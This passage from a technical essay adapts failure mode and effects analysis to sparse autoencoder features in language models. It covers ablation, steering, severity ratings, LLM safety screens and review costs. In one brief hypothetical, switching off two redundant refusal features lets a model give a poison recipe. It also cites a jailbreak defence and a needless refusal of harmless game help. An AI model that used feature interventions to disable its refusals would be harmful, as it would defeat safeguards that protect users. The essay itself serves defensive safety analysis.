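The four candidates support the argument, because none of them is a new kind of failure. A feature's encoder is a function from an input to an output. Wrong inactivity, wrong activity and wrong strength are all cases where fᵢ differs from fᵢ*, so each is an incorrect output for some input. Harmful use is an incorrect output of the whole model.

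Separating wrongly inactive features from wrongly active ones is still useful because the two failures have very different effects and are found by different tests. An engineer would give a smoke alarm two rows for the same reason, one for staying silent in a fire and one for sounding when someone makes toast. A safety monitor built on a wrongly inactive feature misses a danger, while a wrongly active feature may push a reply off its subject or make the model refuse a harmless request.

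The scheme can't supply fᵢ*, and without it an analyst has four rows instead of one but can't fill them in. Salay and colleagues suggest using partial specifications where a complete one is impossible. They doubt that anyone could fully specify how to recognise a pedestrian, because people learn such categories partly from examples. An engineer can still require that a pedestrian be less than nine feet tall, and discard any detection that breaks the rule.

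The equivalent for a feature would be a short list of cases with known answers. For a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets data spill past the memory set aside for it, an analyst could require the feature to be active on 50 programs with the flaw and inactive on the corrected version of each. "Inactive when it should be active" then has a definite meaning, but only for those hundred programs. The function cell should name the test set so that a reader can see which programs the specification covers.

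### Switching a feature off and forcing it on

The effect columns are in a better position because an analyst can cause the failure and observe what follows. Salay and colleagues list fault injection among the safety techniques that carry over to neural networks, for instance by breaking connections or changing weights at random. An intervention on a feature is a more selective form of this, and each candidate failure mode has one that imitates it:

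| Failure mode | Intervention | Text to use |
|---|---|---|
| Inactive when it should be active | Set the strength to zero | Text on which the feature is rightly active |
| Active when it should be inactive | Force the feature to a strength it often has | Text on which it is rightly inactive |
| Wrong strength | Halve or double the strength | Text on which it is active |
| Rightly active, harmful use | Set the strength to zero | Prompts that led to a harmful reply |

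In the last case, turning the feature off tests whether it contributed to the harm. If the harm disappears, the feature was part of the cause.

Switching a feature off, or ablation, needs some care with the reconstruction error. If a researcher replaces the activation x with a reconstruction that lacks feature i, two things change at once: the feature disappears, and so does everything that the dictionary failed to capture. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by adding the error back:

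(x̂ − fᵢ(x)dᵢ) + (x − x̂) = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Removing a feature from the reconstruction and then adding back the reconstruction error gives the original activation minus the feature's contribution. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) mostly compares a full reconstruction with one that lacks the feature. Both omit the error, so it can't distort the difference, but the model is then running on an approximation of its own activations. Adding the error back is closer to how a deployed model works, so it suits a worksheet better.

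To force a feature on, a researcher adds its direction to the activation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use this form:

x′ = x + α mᵢ dᵢ

Here mᵢ is a reference strength, such as the feature's highest value on ordinary text, and α is a multiplier. A small α may have no visible effect, while a large enough one can make the model produce the same few words whatever the prompt. An effect that appears only at ten times the feature's natural maximum shows what the direction can do, but it is poor evidence of what a failure would do in normal use. The effect cells should therefore include α and the feature's normal range.

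### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues developed a score for labels that describe a feature's effect. It measures how much easier the label is to guess from text that the model wrote under the intervention:

S = Eₓ{ E[log p(z | t_I)] − E[log p(z | t)] }

The label is z, and t_I and t are texts that the model generates from the same prompt x, with and without the intervention. The probability p is what the scorer, a language model, assigns to the label given each text, and E is an average over the generated texts and then over the prompts. If a label has a probability of 1 in 1,000 after the ordinary text and 1 in 100 after the altered text, that prompt contributes log 10, or about 2.3. A score near zero means that the label fits no better with the intervention than without it.

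Since a very strong intervention can earn a high score merely by forcing a fixed output, Paulo and colleagues compare features only at equal strength. They define strength as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities:

σ = Eₓ[ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The software adjusts the push for each feature until σ is within about 10% of a target.

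For each feature, the test uses 40 prompts from web text, each cut off at the first token on which the feature is active. The explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, receives the tokens whose probability rose most on 10 of these prompts and writes a label such as "numbers". On the other 30, the model generates up to eight new tokens with and without the intervention. The scorer then receives each text, followed by a statement that the passage "contains an amplified amount of" whatever the label names.

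At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained dictionary scored higher than random directions, and the gap grew with stronger interventions. Shuffling the labels among the features also lowered the scores. The method therefore picks up real effects, but a score can't serve as the effect entry because it measures how recognisable a change is. A harmful change that no short phrase describes would score badly. Eight tokens are also too few to show whether the model completes an insecure program or gives bad medical advice.

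Paulo and colleagues then compared these scores with fuzzing scores and found a slight negative relation. Features whose inputs were hard to describe tended to have effects that were somewhat easier to describe. Each feature had two separately written labels, one for the text that activates it and one for its effect, so this result doesn't mean that a good label predicts effects badly. The relation largely disappeared in early layers, where all intervention scores were low, and in the model's last layer, for reasons they call less clear.

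Even if this relation is weak, a team that discards every feature with a low fuzzing score will lose some of the rows whose effects it could have described most easily.

### Clear labels and unclear effects

Huang and colleagues found little evidence that GPT-2 neurons carry the concepts in their labels. Three later studies of sparse autoencoders examine the gap between labels and effects in different ways, but none compares individual labels with measured effects.

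Wang and colleagues compared whole dictionaries. They trained 90 of them on three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five types of autoencoder at six levels of sparsity. A dictionary's interpretability score was the average detection accuracy of its labels. For the steering score, they forced on 100 features per dictionary while the model followed ordinary instructions. A judge rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and combined the ratings in a harmonic mean:

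score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply scores zero overall if any of its three ratings is zero. The rank correlation between interpretability and steering (Kendall's τ) was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two dictionaries was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest dictionaries, at 0.54, and unclear among the densest.

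The steering scores were low, averaging between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2. Forcing a feature with a sensible label on usually didn't produce a fluent reply that followed the instruction and contained the concept. The score combines three ratings, so it can also be low because the intervention ruined the model's grammar. A label about cake wouldn't suggest that effect, but it is worth recording in an FMEA.

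Wang and colleagues next selected the features that most changed how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities were. This raised the steering scores to between 0.29 and 0.40. The correlation between a dictionary's interpretability and its gain from this selection was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. They take this as a sign that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the gain is a percentage of the dictionary's original score. Dictionaries that steered badly at first had more room to improve, and they tended to be less interpretable. The 0.298 is the safer figure to use, but it describes whole dictionaries, so a reviewer can't use it to judge whether the label in one row predicts that feature's effect.

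Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give a reason labels might miss effects. They infer a feature's possible effects from the model's weights, without example text. One of their measures resembles vocabulary projection, the output-based method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to generate labels. A feature passes if the tokens it promotes are similar in spelling and meaning and it mainly influences a few of them.

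On average, about 24% of the features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B passed the test, and about 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to more than half in the last. These shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose by inspection, so the exact values mean little. Their ablations are firmer evidence. Liu and Deng switched off features that had passed, each on the text that activated it most, and measured how much the score of its most associated token changed. In 88% to 100% of pairs, the change was larger than for a comparable feature that had failed.

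Many of the remaining features may have effects that no list of tokens would show. Attention lets each token in a language model use information from earlier ones, and Liu and Deng identified features that influence where the next layer's attention goes. They switched off features that seemed to concentrate a token's attention on a few targets. In the typical pair, this changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as switching off a comparable feature. For features that seemed to attract attention from later tokens, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

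Suppose a chat assistant has a feature, labelled "commands and requests", that makes the model more likely to attend to an opening instruction later in the conversation. If the feature failed, the model might ignore the instruction in later replies. A reader would not expect this effect from the label or from a list of the tokens the feature promotes. The local effect entry should therefore describe which part of the text the model stops using.

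Liu and Deng tested each feature on the text that activated it most, which leaves open whether its effect is the same elsewhere. Hoang and colleagues examined this for three dictionaries of about 65,000 features, all for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They switched off the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed each time. If Δₐ and Δ_b are the changes in two contexts, the average agreement over n contexts is:

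C = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ cos(Δₐ, Δ_b)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different contexts. A value near 1 means removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction, and a value near zero means the changes have little in common or cancel out. Hoang and colleagues also tested for looser patterns, such as changes that stay within a few directions.

Some features were selected because they helped the model recall which country a city is in. Of the 10,632 selections with enough data, only 25 had effects with one consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the dictionary, fitted a looser pattern of a few directions. Other features were selected because they were active throughout tasks that depend on the prompt, such as copying a word from earlier in the text. Of these 239 selections, three had a consistent direction, three stayed within a few directions, 74 had diffuse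 effects, and 159 fitted none of these categories.

Given these figures, an effect entry like "makes the word France more likely" won't work for most of the features in the study. Their effects may still be predictable. A feature that helps the model copy a word will promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its measured effects are spread across many tokens, but "helps copy the earlier word" describes both cases. The effect cell may therefore need to describe an operation instead of naming a word, and a person has to confirm that description across many prompts. The study covers one layer of a small model and leaves many features without a category, which limits what anyone can conclude from it.

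### A complete row

The reputation feature that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B is a good test case because its effect is clearer than its input. It is number 157 in a layer-32 dictionary of about 131,000 features. Suppose a company uses the model to write short profiles of real people from documents the company supplies, and forbids any judgment of character that the documents don't contain.

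| Column | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Gemma 2 9B, layer 32, 131,000-feature dictionary, feature 157 | Evidence |
| Function, observed | Active where the likely next words concern reputation | Evidence, but weak: the detection score is 0.6, and guessing gives 0.5 |
| Function, required | Active only where the documents discuss the person's reputation | A decision by the company |
| Failure mode | Active when it should be inactive, on documents that give only dates and employers | Guesswork |
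| Cause | Blank | None |
| Local effect | Words about reputation become more likely | Evidence from an intervention, on general web text |
| System effect | The profile makes an unsupported claim about a real person's reputation | Guesswork |
| Severity | To be rated from the system effect | None yet |
| Occurrence | Blank | None |
| Detection | An editor compares each claim with the documents | Guesswork about how well the editor does it |
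| Action | Test the failure mode and system effect before changing anything | A judgment |

Only three cells are based on published evidence, and the evidence for one of them is weak. The row still reads smoothly from the feature to the damaged reputation, which is a reason to keep the "basis" column on the worksheet itself. Without it, a reviewer could not tell that the step from likely words to a false claim is an assumption.

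An analyst could test that step with fairly little work. The model writes a few hundred profiles from documents that don't mention reputation, and the software records where feature 157 is active. If it is never active, the failure mode has no support so far. If it is active in some profiles, the model writes those again with the feature off, and someone who doesn't know which version is which marks the unsupported claims. Switching off a different feature of similar strength, as Liu and Deng did, would show whether any disturbance has the same result.

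If the claims disappear only when feature 157 is off, that result supports the system effect for this use of the model. If the claims remain with the feature off, they don't depend on it, and the row describes either a harmless activation or one part of a larger failure.

Even a positive result would not establish the cause. The feature is active where words about reputation are already likely, so layers before layer 32 may have started to shift the output towards the claim. In that case, the feature would pass the error along, and switching it off might fix the profile without correcting the error at its source.

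### Failures that need several features

The worked row is written as if its failure were the only one in the system. The 1980 standard drops that assumption for failures that would go unnoticed. Almost every feature failure would go unnoticed, because nobody monitors a feature's strength while the model is in use, so an analyst following the standard would have to look for combined failures in nearly every row of the worksheet.

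Hoang and colleagues provide evidence that groups of features can matter a great deal. They chose features that were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task, then switched the whole group off at the last token of the prompt. They kept only examples that the model had answered correctly, so its accuracy before the intervention was 100%. For comparison, they switched off groups of the same size with similar frequency and strength:

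| Task | Type of autoencoder | Features off | Accuracy | Accuracy with comparison groups off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the word that the prompt assigns to certain trigger words | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Apply a rule about invented words, such as "every storpist is a stopin" | Matryoshka | 20 | 17.9% | 92.1% |
| Copy the word that followed an earlier phrase | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Copy the word that followed an earlier phrase | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |

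Nine features out of about 65,000 were thus enough to ruin one task. The experiment doesn't show that every member of a group is necessary, or how much damage each would do alone. To find that out, an analyst would have to compare the joint effect with the separate ones. If H(A) is the harm from failure A alone and H(A, B) is the harm from both together, the part that separate rows can't show is:

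J = H(A, B) − H(A) − H(B)

Two features might each be enough to make the model refuse a request for a poison recipe. Switching off either one would change nothing, because the other would still trigger the refusal, but with both off the model would give the recipe. Each feature's row would correctly record "no effect", but the worksheet would miss the dangerous failure that occurs when both are off.

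Testing every combination is impossible in practice because even a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs and more than 700 billion groups of three. The interference measure that Costa and Tolooshams propose could suggest pairs to test first, but two features that back each other up needn't have similar directions or be active on the same token.

Harmful use can involve many features without any of them failing. A fraudulent email that claims to come from a bank might draw on features for bank names, polite business letters, urgency and web links. Each feature would be active for a good reason, and the model also needs all of them for legitimate email, so an analyst who read their worksheet rows one at a time would find nothing to correct.

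The alternative is to start from the harm, as engineers do in fault tree analysis, and trace the combinations of failures that could produce it. For a language model, an analyst could collect prompts that lead to fraudulent emails, find the features that are more active on these prompts than on prompts for honest emails, and switch those features off in groups. If switching off a group prevents the fraud without affecting honest emails, the group would get a single row, with the behaviour as the failure mode and the features listed in the item column. Like any functional analysis, this method finds only the harms that someone has thought of.

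## Assigning severity

Once a row has a system effect, the team can rate how bad that effect would be. The rating depends on where the model is deployed and what people do with its replies, and a feature label includes neither piece of information.

### A scale for end effects

The Department of Defense's 1980 standard sorts failure modes into four severity categories by their worst potential consequence:

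| Category | Name | Worst potential consequence |
|---|---|---|
| I | Catastrophic | Death, or loss of the whole system, such as an aircraft or a ship |
| II | Critical | Severe injury, major property damage, or system damage that ends the mission |
| III | Marginal | Minor injury, minor property damage, or system damage that delays or degrades the mission |
| IV | Minor | No injury or damage, but unscheduled maintenance or repair |

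Each severity category describes a loss to people, property or the mission, regardless of which part failed. The failures of two identical bolts can therefore belong in different categories if one bolt holds a tray table and the other holds a wing.

The wording needs adapting for a language model, because giving a lethal answer doesn't damage the model or make it need repair. Where the usual loss statements don't fit, the standard lets the analyst write similar ones about the system's inputs or outputs, subject to the customer's approval. A hospital could then reserve Category I for replies that might kill a patient if staff acted on them.

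Suppose a feature labelled "units of mass" helps a model keep grams and milligrams apart. The failure mode is that the feature is inactive when it should be active, and the local effect is that the model writes "grams" for "milligrams". The severity depends on the setting:

| Where the model is at work | System effect | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quiz questions for a physics class | A question has the wrong answer | IV |
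| Filling in customs forms for a spice importer | The wrong weight holds up a shipment | III |
| Calculating doses for hospital patients | A patient receives a thousand times the intended dose | I |

A nurse might well notice the last error, but that belongs in the detection column and doesn't lower the severity. The label is the same in all three rows, so neither a person nor a model could choose a severity category from it.

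Severity is also a property of a failure mode, not of a feature. A chat assistant may explain how to commit a crime when a refusal feature is wrongly inactive, and that failure deserves a much higher severity rating than refusing a harmless request when the feature is wrongly active.

### Rating features from example text

The nearest thing to an automated severity column is a language model that rates how closely a feature relates to safety. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this for reward models, which score replies so that developers can train another model to write higher-scoring ones. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies, then trained a dictionary of 16,384 features for each model. They ranked the features by how differently each one responded to preferred and rejected replies.

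GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features. Its prompt described the task and listed tokens on which the feature was active, with the strength and surrounding text for each. The model had to answer with a score and a brief explanation, using this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | A strong link to safety, which may be harmful content or a refusal |
| 4 | A safety issue of some kind |
| 3 | A partial link, or one that is hard to judge |
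| 2 | A weak link and only small problems |
| 1 | Nothing to do with safety, as with ordinary questions |

Shi and colleagues kept only features that scored 5, and used 32 of them in their main experiments. To check the ratings, they had GPT-4o and human annotators rate 500 random features using the same prompt. The two scores matched for more than 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points. GPT-4o's scores for another random sample covered the scale fairly evenly, so the agreement probably doesn't come from both GPT-4o and the annotators giving nearly every feature a 1.

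Shi and colleagues also used the 32 features as a group to choose 5% of the training pairs, then swapped the preferred and rejected replies in those pairs. The smaller reward model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat didn't fall. Swapping the replies in a random 5% of pairs barely changed the safety score. The method clearly finds features related to safety.

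The check with annotators also validated relevance. People and GPT-4o agreed on whether a feature's subject was safety, but neither had to say what would happen if the feature failed. The top score explicitly covers both unsafe content and refusals. Shi and colleagues describe one feature that responds to cybercrime and hacking and another that responds to refusals to give illegal guidance, and both can earn a 5.

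GPT-4o's explanations could also mislead an analyst about the direction of a feature's effect. It described the top-ranked feature, 1472, as content that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. Yet this feature was more active on the preferred replies, and in one example about classism it led the reward model to favour the preferred reply. An analyst with only the explanation might recommend switching the feature off, which could remove a protection.

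Feature 11702 has the opposite problem. Shi and colleagues list it among the features linked to unsafe behaviour because it was more active on rejected replies. But GPT-4o and the human annotators both describe it as active where the text avoids harm and encourages respect. In one example, the rejected reply refuses to explain a move in the video game *Dark Souls*. If the feature contributes to a failure there, it is needless caution, which an analyst would rate as far less severe than helping with a real attack.

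### Rating features from labels alone

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used a cheaper filter that needs no example text. Their software fetched each feature's label from Neuronpedia and passed it to Qwen 2.5 7B, an open model small enough to run on their own hardware. The prompt told the model to act as an AI safety expert and decide whether the label was related to AI safety. It listed eight kinds of related feature:

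- violent, hateful or discriminatory content
- deception
- leaks of private information
- dangerous or illegal advice
- emotional manipulation
- bias
- refusals and safety boundaries
- moral judgment

The list again groups harmful content with refusals, and it is also very broad. Wang, Ma and colleagues' examples of safety-relevant features include "Governance and ethics in research" and "Legal considerations and regulations". Both subjects are related to safety, but neither label describes a harm.

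Wang, Ma and colleagues report no human check of the filter's answers, and their other results can't replace one. They developed a way to fine-tune models to refuse harmful requests, and Gemma 2 9B replied safely to 99.6% of the prompts in one test after this fine-tuning. They chose the features for the method by comparing activations on safe and unsafe replies, and used the labels to interpret the choice, so the fine-tuning could work just as well if the filter's answers were wrong.

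In one experiment, raising 50 safety-related features together to 2.5 times their normal strength while Gemma 2 2B answered harmful prompts lowered the average toxicity score of its replies from 0.42 to 0.28. This is evidence that the group affects the replies, but it can't show which of the 50 features matter or how severe the effect would be if one failed.

Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels can have high recall and poor precision, meaning that a label covers the text that activates its feature but also a lot of text that doesn't. A filter that reads only the label inherits this error. On a dictionary like the one Meng and colleagues checked by hand, where few features had an accurate label, most of the descriptions the filter judged would not fit their features.

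### Features with harmless labels

Labels can also make a relevant feature look irrelevant. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The researchers chose features by changes in activation rather than by their labels, because of the limitations of current automatic labelling.

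The top-ranked feature for Llama 3.1 8B had a label about legal questions of free speech and assembly, which seems relevant. Labels for the next five included the punctuation of web links, music artists, health-conscious drinks, and Java classes for input and output. Four of the top 25 features had no label because Neuronpedia had no activating text for them.

A filter like the one Wang, Ma and colleagues used would almost certainly reject the drinks and Java classes features. It would probably also reject the music artists feature, whose label leaves out the content that matters for safety. Assogba and colleagues found that many of the texts that activate this feature mention dangerous behaviour, harm or other sensitive subjects.

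This doesn't prove that a feature for healthy drinks protects the model. The defence changes many features at once, so some of the 25 may contribute nothing, and Assogba and colleagues leave targeted tests of these features to later work. They also say that individual features remain quite hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour. Still, a harmless label is poor evidence for a low severity rating, and a feature without a label lacks even that evidence.

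### How consistently people rate severity

The human ratings that might serve as a standard are inconsistent. Shebl, Franklin and Barber studied FMEA in a UK hospital setting in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?* Separate groups analysed the same process and did not reach similar conclusions about the potential failures and their severity, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety.

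The same researchers compared FMEA results with actual incidents in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (2012). Two teams, from two large teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust, had each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Three years of the trust's incident reports contained 22 relevant incidents, and the teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most common type of incident in the reports, which accounted for seven of the other nine.

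The severity ratings didn't match the reports either. Staff had recorded no harm or minor harm for the 13 incidents that the teams had foreseen. The teams had rated the equivalent failures between 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, where 8 meant a major injury, and most of these ratings were between 5 and 7. The correlation between the two sets of severity ratings was 0.42 and not statistically significant.

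Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have assumed the worst, while people who file a report already know what happened to the patient. This is a fair explanation and makes the gap look less like an error, because the 1980 standard tells analysts to rate the worst potential consequence, and 13 incidents are too few to include many worst cases. The low correlation is more worrying than the high scores, since even a pessimistic team should be able to put failures in roughly the right order. But the study has too few incidents to establish whether these teams did.

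Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 other health professionals to comment on the worksheets. Only three replied, all medical consultants. One pointed out missing failures, such as not checking for allergies, and thought that some failures deserved a much higher priority.

In his thesis, *Investigation of Human Subjectivity during Failure Mode Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, Banghart (2016) ran an experiment on severity ratings alone. Participants rated the severity of failure modes for three aircraft systems. For two of the systems, they also received records of past failures and accidents that were irrelevant to the failure modes. The participants couldn't separate relevant from irrelevant information, and more information seemed to make their ratings less cautious. Neither the quality of the information nor the participants' experience made a difference.

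The amount of information and the aircraft system changed together, so some of the shift may come from the systems themselves. If the result holds, it is a concern for feature worksheets, because a reviewer who opens a row may find 40 example texts, two labels and half a dozen scores, few of which bear on what happens to a user. Banghart concludes that an FMEA needs to include an assessment of data quality.

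### Language models in ordinary FMEA

Engineers have also tried language models on conventional worksheets, where the items are pieces of equipment. In IBM's FMEA Builder (2024), the models draft entries under an expert's supervision. The developers found that the models could generate over half of a worksheet's key content correctly. That is a useful start for an expert who can recognise the wrong entries, and current models may well do better.

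The result is weak evidence about features, however. A model may have learned from the manuals, maintenance records and earlier FMEAs that people have written for pumps and motors, but no such literature exists for feature 157 of a layer-32 dictionary. Rating severity is also a different task from drafting plausible entries, and it needs a separate test that compares the model's ratings with those of people who know the setting.

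### Screening a million features

People can't rate a million features by hand, so a team would want a model to screen them first. Suppose that 1,000 of the million have a failure mode in Category I or II. The screen flags 95% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 98% of the rest (its specificity). These figures are invented, and no published screen for severe features is known to be this good. The results would be:

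| | Severe | Not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 flag in 22 is correct, for the same reason that a good label for a rare feature can be wrong about nearly every passage it picks out. The specificity would have to rise from 98% to about 99.9% for half of the flags to be correct.

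The 50 missed features are a more serious problem than the false alarms, because reviewers will see the false alarms. The missed ones make up only about one in 19,600 of the 979,070 unflagged features. A team that checked 3,000 unflagged features at random would probably find no severe ones. If it found none, it could be 95% confident only that the screen had missed fewer than about 980.

A second screen with the same accuracy could reduce either kind of error, but not both. If the two screens made their mistakes independently, the numbers would be roughly:

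| Rule for flagging a feature | Severe features found | Severe features missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| Both screens agree | 902 | 98 | 400 | 69% |
| Either screen is enough | 998 | 2 | 39,560 | 2.5% |

Two screens that use the same label are unlikely to make independent mistakes. If the first model passed over a feature labeled "health-conscious drinks", a second model given that label will too, however different the two models are. The second screen should therefore use other evidence, such as text from the intended setting or the measured effect of an intervention.

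The screen's sensitivity is hard to measure. If 1 feature in 1,000 is severe, a random sample of 500 features (the size of the human check in *SAFER*) has a 39% chance of containing at least one. A screen could agree with people on nearly all of the sample and still miss every severe feature in the dictionary.

To measure sensitivity, the team needs a test set of features it already knows to be severe. Suppose it has 100 and the screen finds 95. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, so the screen could miss between 20 and 110 of the 1,000. It may miss more, because the severe features a team already knows about are probably the easiest to recognise.

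### A rating that a team can defend

The row for feature 157, from the company that writes profiles of real people, still has an empty severity cell. Its system effect is an unsupported claim about someone's reputation. The company first needs loss statements that fit its business:

| Category | Worst potential consequence of a profile |
|---|---|
| I | The person dies or comes to serious physical harm, for example after a false accusation |
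| II | The person loses a job or a contract |
| III | The person is embarrassed, and the company has to publish a correction |
| IV | An editor has to rewrite a clumsy sentence |

Two people who know how clients use the profiles should then rate the row without seeing each other's answer. They need the system effect, the evidence for it, and a few typical profiles. Because of Banghart's result, it is better not to show them the feature's other examples and scores. If one rater chooses II because an employer might read the profile, and the other chooses III, the cautious course is to enter II and keep both ratings with the reasons. The average would have no meaning because the ratings are ranks.

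Nobody has yet confirmed that feature 157 produces unsupported claims. That doubt belongs in the "basis" column and shouldn't lower the severity. If nobody can state a row's system effect, as with a silent feature, its severity cell should say "unknown".

After a batch of rows, the team can check how well its raters agree. The plain percentage of identical ratings can be misleading when most rows are harmless. If two raters each marked a random 5% of rows as severe, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them without any judgment at all. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

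κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of identical ratings and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The two random raters would have a kappa of about zero, and perfect agreement gives 1. Weighted kappa treats a disagreement between II and III as smaller than one between I and IV, which suits a severity scale. If kappa is low, the loss statements probably need clearer wording or examples, and the team should revise them before rating more rows.

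Incident reports are a check from outside the team, especially for failures that nobody listed, like the omitted doses. They are weaker grounds for lowering a rating, since a few mild incidents don't rule out a severe one. The team also has to rate every row again if the company uses the model in a new setting. If the company began writing profiles for courts to use in sentencing, for example, the same unsupported claim could send someone to prison.

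A language model can still help by suggesting consequences that the raters hadn't thought of, or by flagging rows for them to rate first. Its scores should go in a separate column headed "safety relevance", so that nobody mistakes a relevance score of 5 for a severity of 5. The present evidence supports using high scores to decide which rows to look at sooner, but not using low scores to justify low severity ratings.

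## Budgeting the machine work and the human review

A machine-written label with two scores costs little more than a cent, while a minute of an expert's time costs more than a dollar. The budget for a feature worksheet therefore depends mainly on how many rows people read and how long they spend on each.

### The price of labels and scores

Paulo and colleagues estimate that their pipeline can write a million labels for $200. Scoring costs much more, because the scorer reads 100 test passages for each feature and the software repeats the instructions with every batch. Converted from their estimates for 100,000 features, the prices for a million are:

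| Score | Tokens per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (uses a small separate model) | 4,000 | $500 | Not applicable |
| Detection | 17,200 | $5,900 | $55,000 |
| Fuzzing | 19,800 | $6,800 | $62,000 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $36,000 | $315,000 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | 543,600 | $187,000 | $2.2 million |

The cheaper form of simulation requires the probabilities that the scorer assigns to the tokens in its own prompt. Providers of the leading closed models don't supply these, so a team that depends on such a model would pay the price listed in the last row.

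One study paid a much higher rate than these estimates. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 features that were each mainly active in one language. They paid about $50, with $5 going to labels and $45 to scoring by detection and fuzzing. At that rate, a million features would cost about $9,300 to label and $83,000 to score.

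The choice of model can explain the difference in scoring costs. Paulo and colleagues' figures imply that Llama 70B cost about $0.34 per million tokens. Andrylie and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a commercial model. If their scorer read as much text per feature as Paulo and colleagues' did, they paid about $2.25 per million tokens, or 6.6 times as much.

The labels cost 46 times as much, and the price per token explains only part of the difference. The $200 estimate looks too low, because forty examples of 32 tokens come to 1,280 tokens, which would cost about $440 per million features at the Llama price before any instructions or answer. The 2025 bill suggests about 4,100 tokens per label, or $1,400 per million features at the Llama price. That estimate is rough because the $5 is rounded, but labels are a small part of the machine cost either way.

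In July 2024, EleutherAI quoted $125 per million features for detection or fuzzing with GPT-4o mini, but that price covered only five test passages per feature. With 100 passages, the price would be about $2,500.

All these prices are from 2024 and 2025, and a team should replace them with the current ones:

cost per million features = T_in · p_in + T_out · p_out

T_in and T_out are the tokens that the model reads and writes for each feature, and p_in and p_out are the prices in dollars per million tokens. One label, one detection score and one fuzzing score together need about 40,700 input tokens and 520 output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens, for example, the total would be about $42,800. Some providers charge less for repeated text, which makes up around 70% of the scoring input.

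Scoring with 200 passages instead of 100 doubles the cost, and using three independent draws plus one run with shuffled labels multiplies it by four again. Detection and fuzzing would then cost about $101,000 per million features at the Llama price and $667,000 at the GPT-4.1 price. It makes more sense to score everything once and repeat the tests only for rows that might stay on the worksheet. These figures exclude the cost of running the model under study to collect activations and of the interventions that fill the effect columns.

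### Three experts and 16,384 features

The closest published evidence on how long human review takes comes from a case study in *DECODE*, which presents a system for checking automatic labels. Three researchers with one to three years of interpretability experience each used the system on the same dictionary of 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they could see 20 examples, labels from three explainers and nine scores.

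The expert worked in three stages. The expert first compared pairs of similar features, looking for pairs that split one concept arbitrarily. For the remaining features, the expert then checked whether the labels fitted the examples. If they didn't, the expert decided whether the labels had missed a pattern in the wording or context, or whether the examples had no coherent pattern, which *DECODE* calls noisy activation.

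Nobody could examine all 16,384 features in about two hours of labelling, so a classifier learned from each expert's decisions and assigned a category to the rest. The software selected cases for the expert to label, starting with typical ones, then those closest to the classifier's decision boundary, and finally those where the predictions of two other classifiers differed from the first's.

The table gives the results for each expert. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

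| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual labels | 138 | 167 | 168 |
| Minutes of labelling | 127 | 112 | 132 |
| Features with a final category by hand | 88 | 85 | 106 |
| Final total: well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Final total: noisy activation | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Macro-F1, manual labels | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Macro-F1, classifier's labels | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

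A single decision took between 0.5 and 1.1 minutes on average, depending on the expert and the stage. The last stage was the slowest for all three experts. Because a feature can need several decisions before it has a final category, the time per feature was longer, at 1.25 to 1.44 minutes. This is each expert's total time divided by the number of features they finished by hand.

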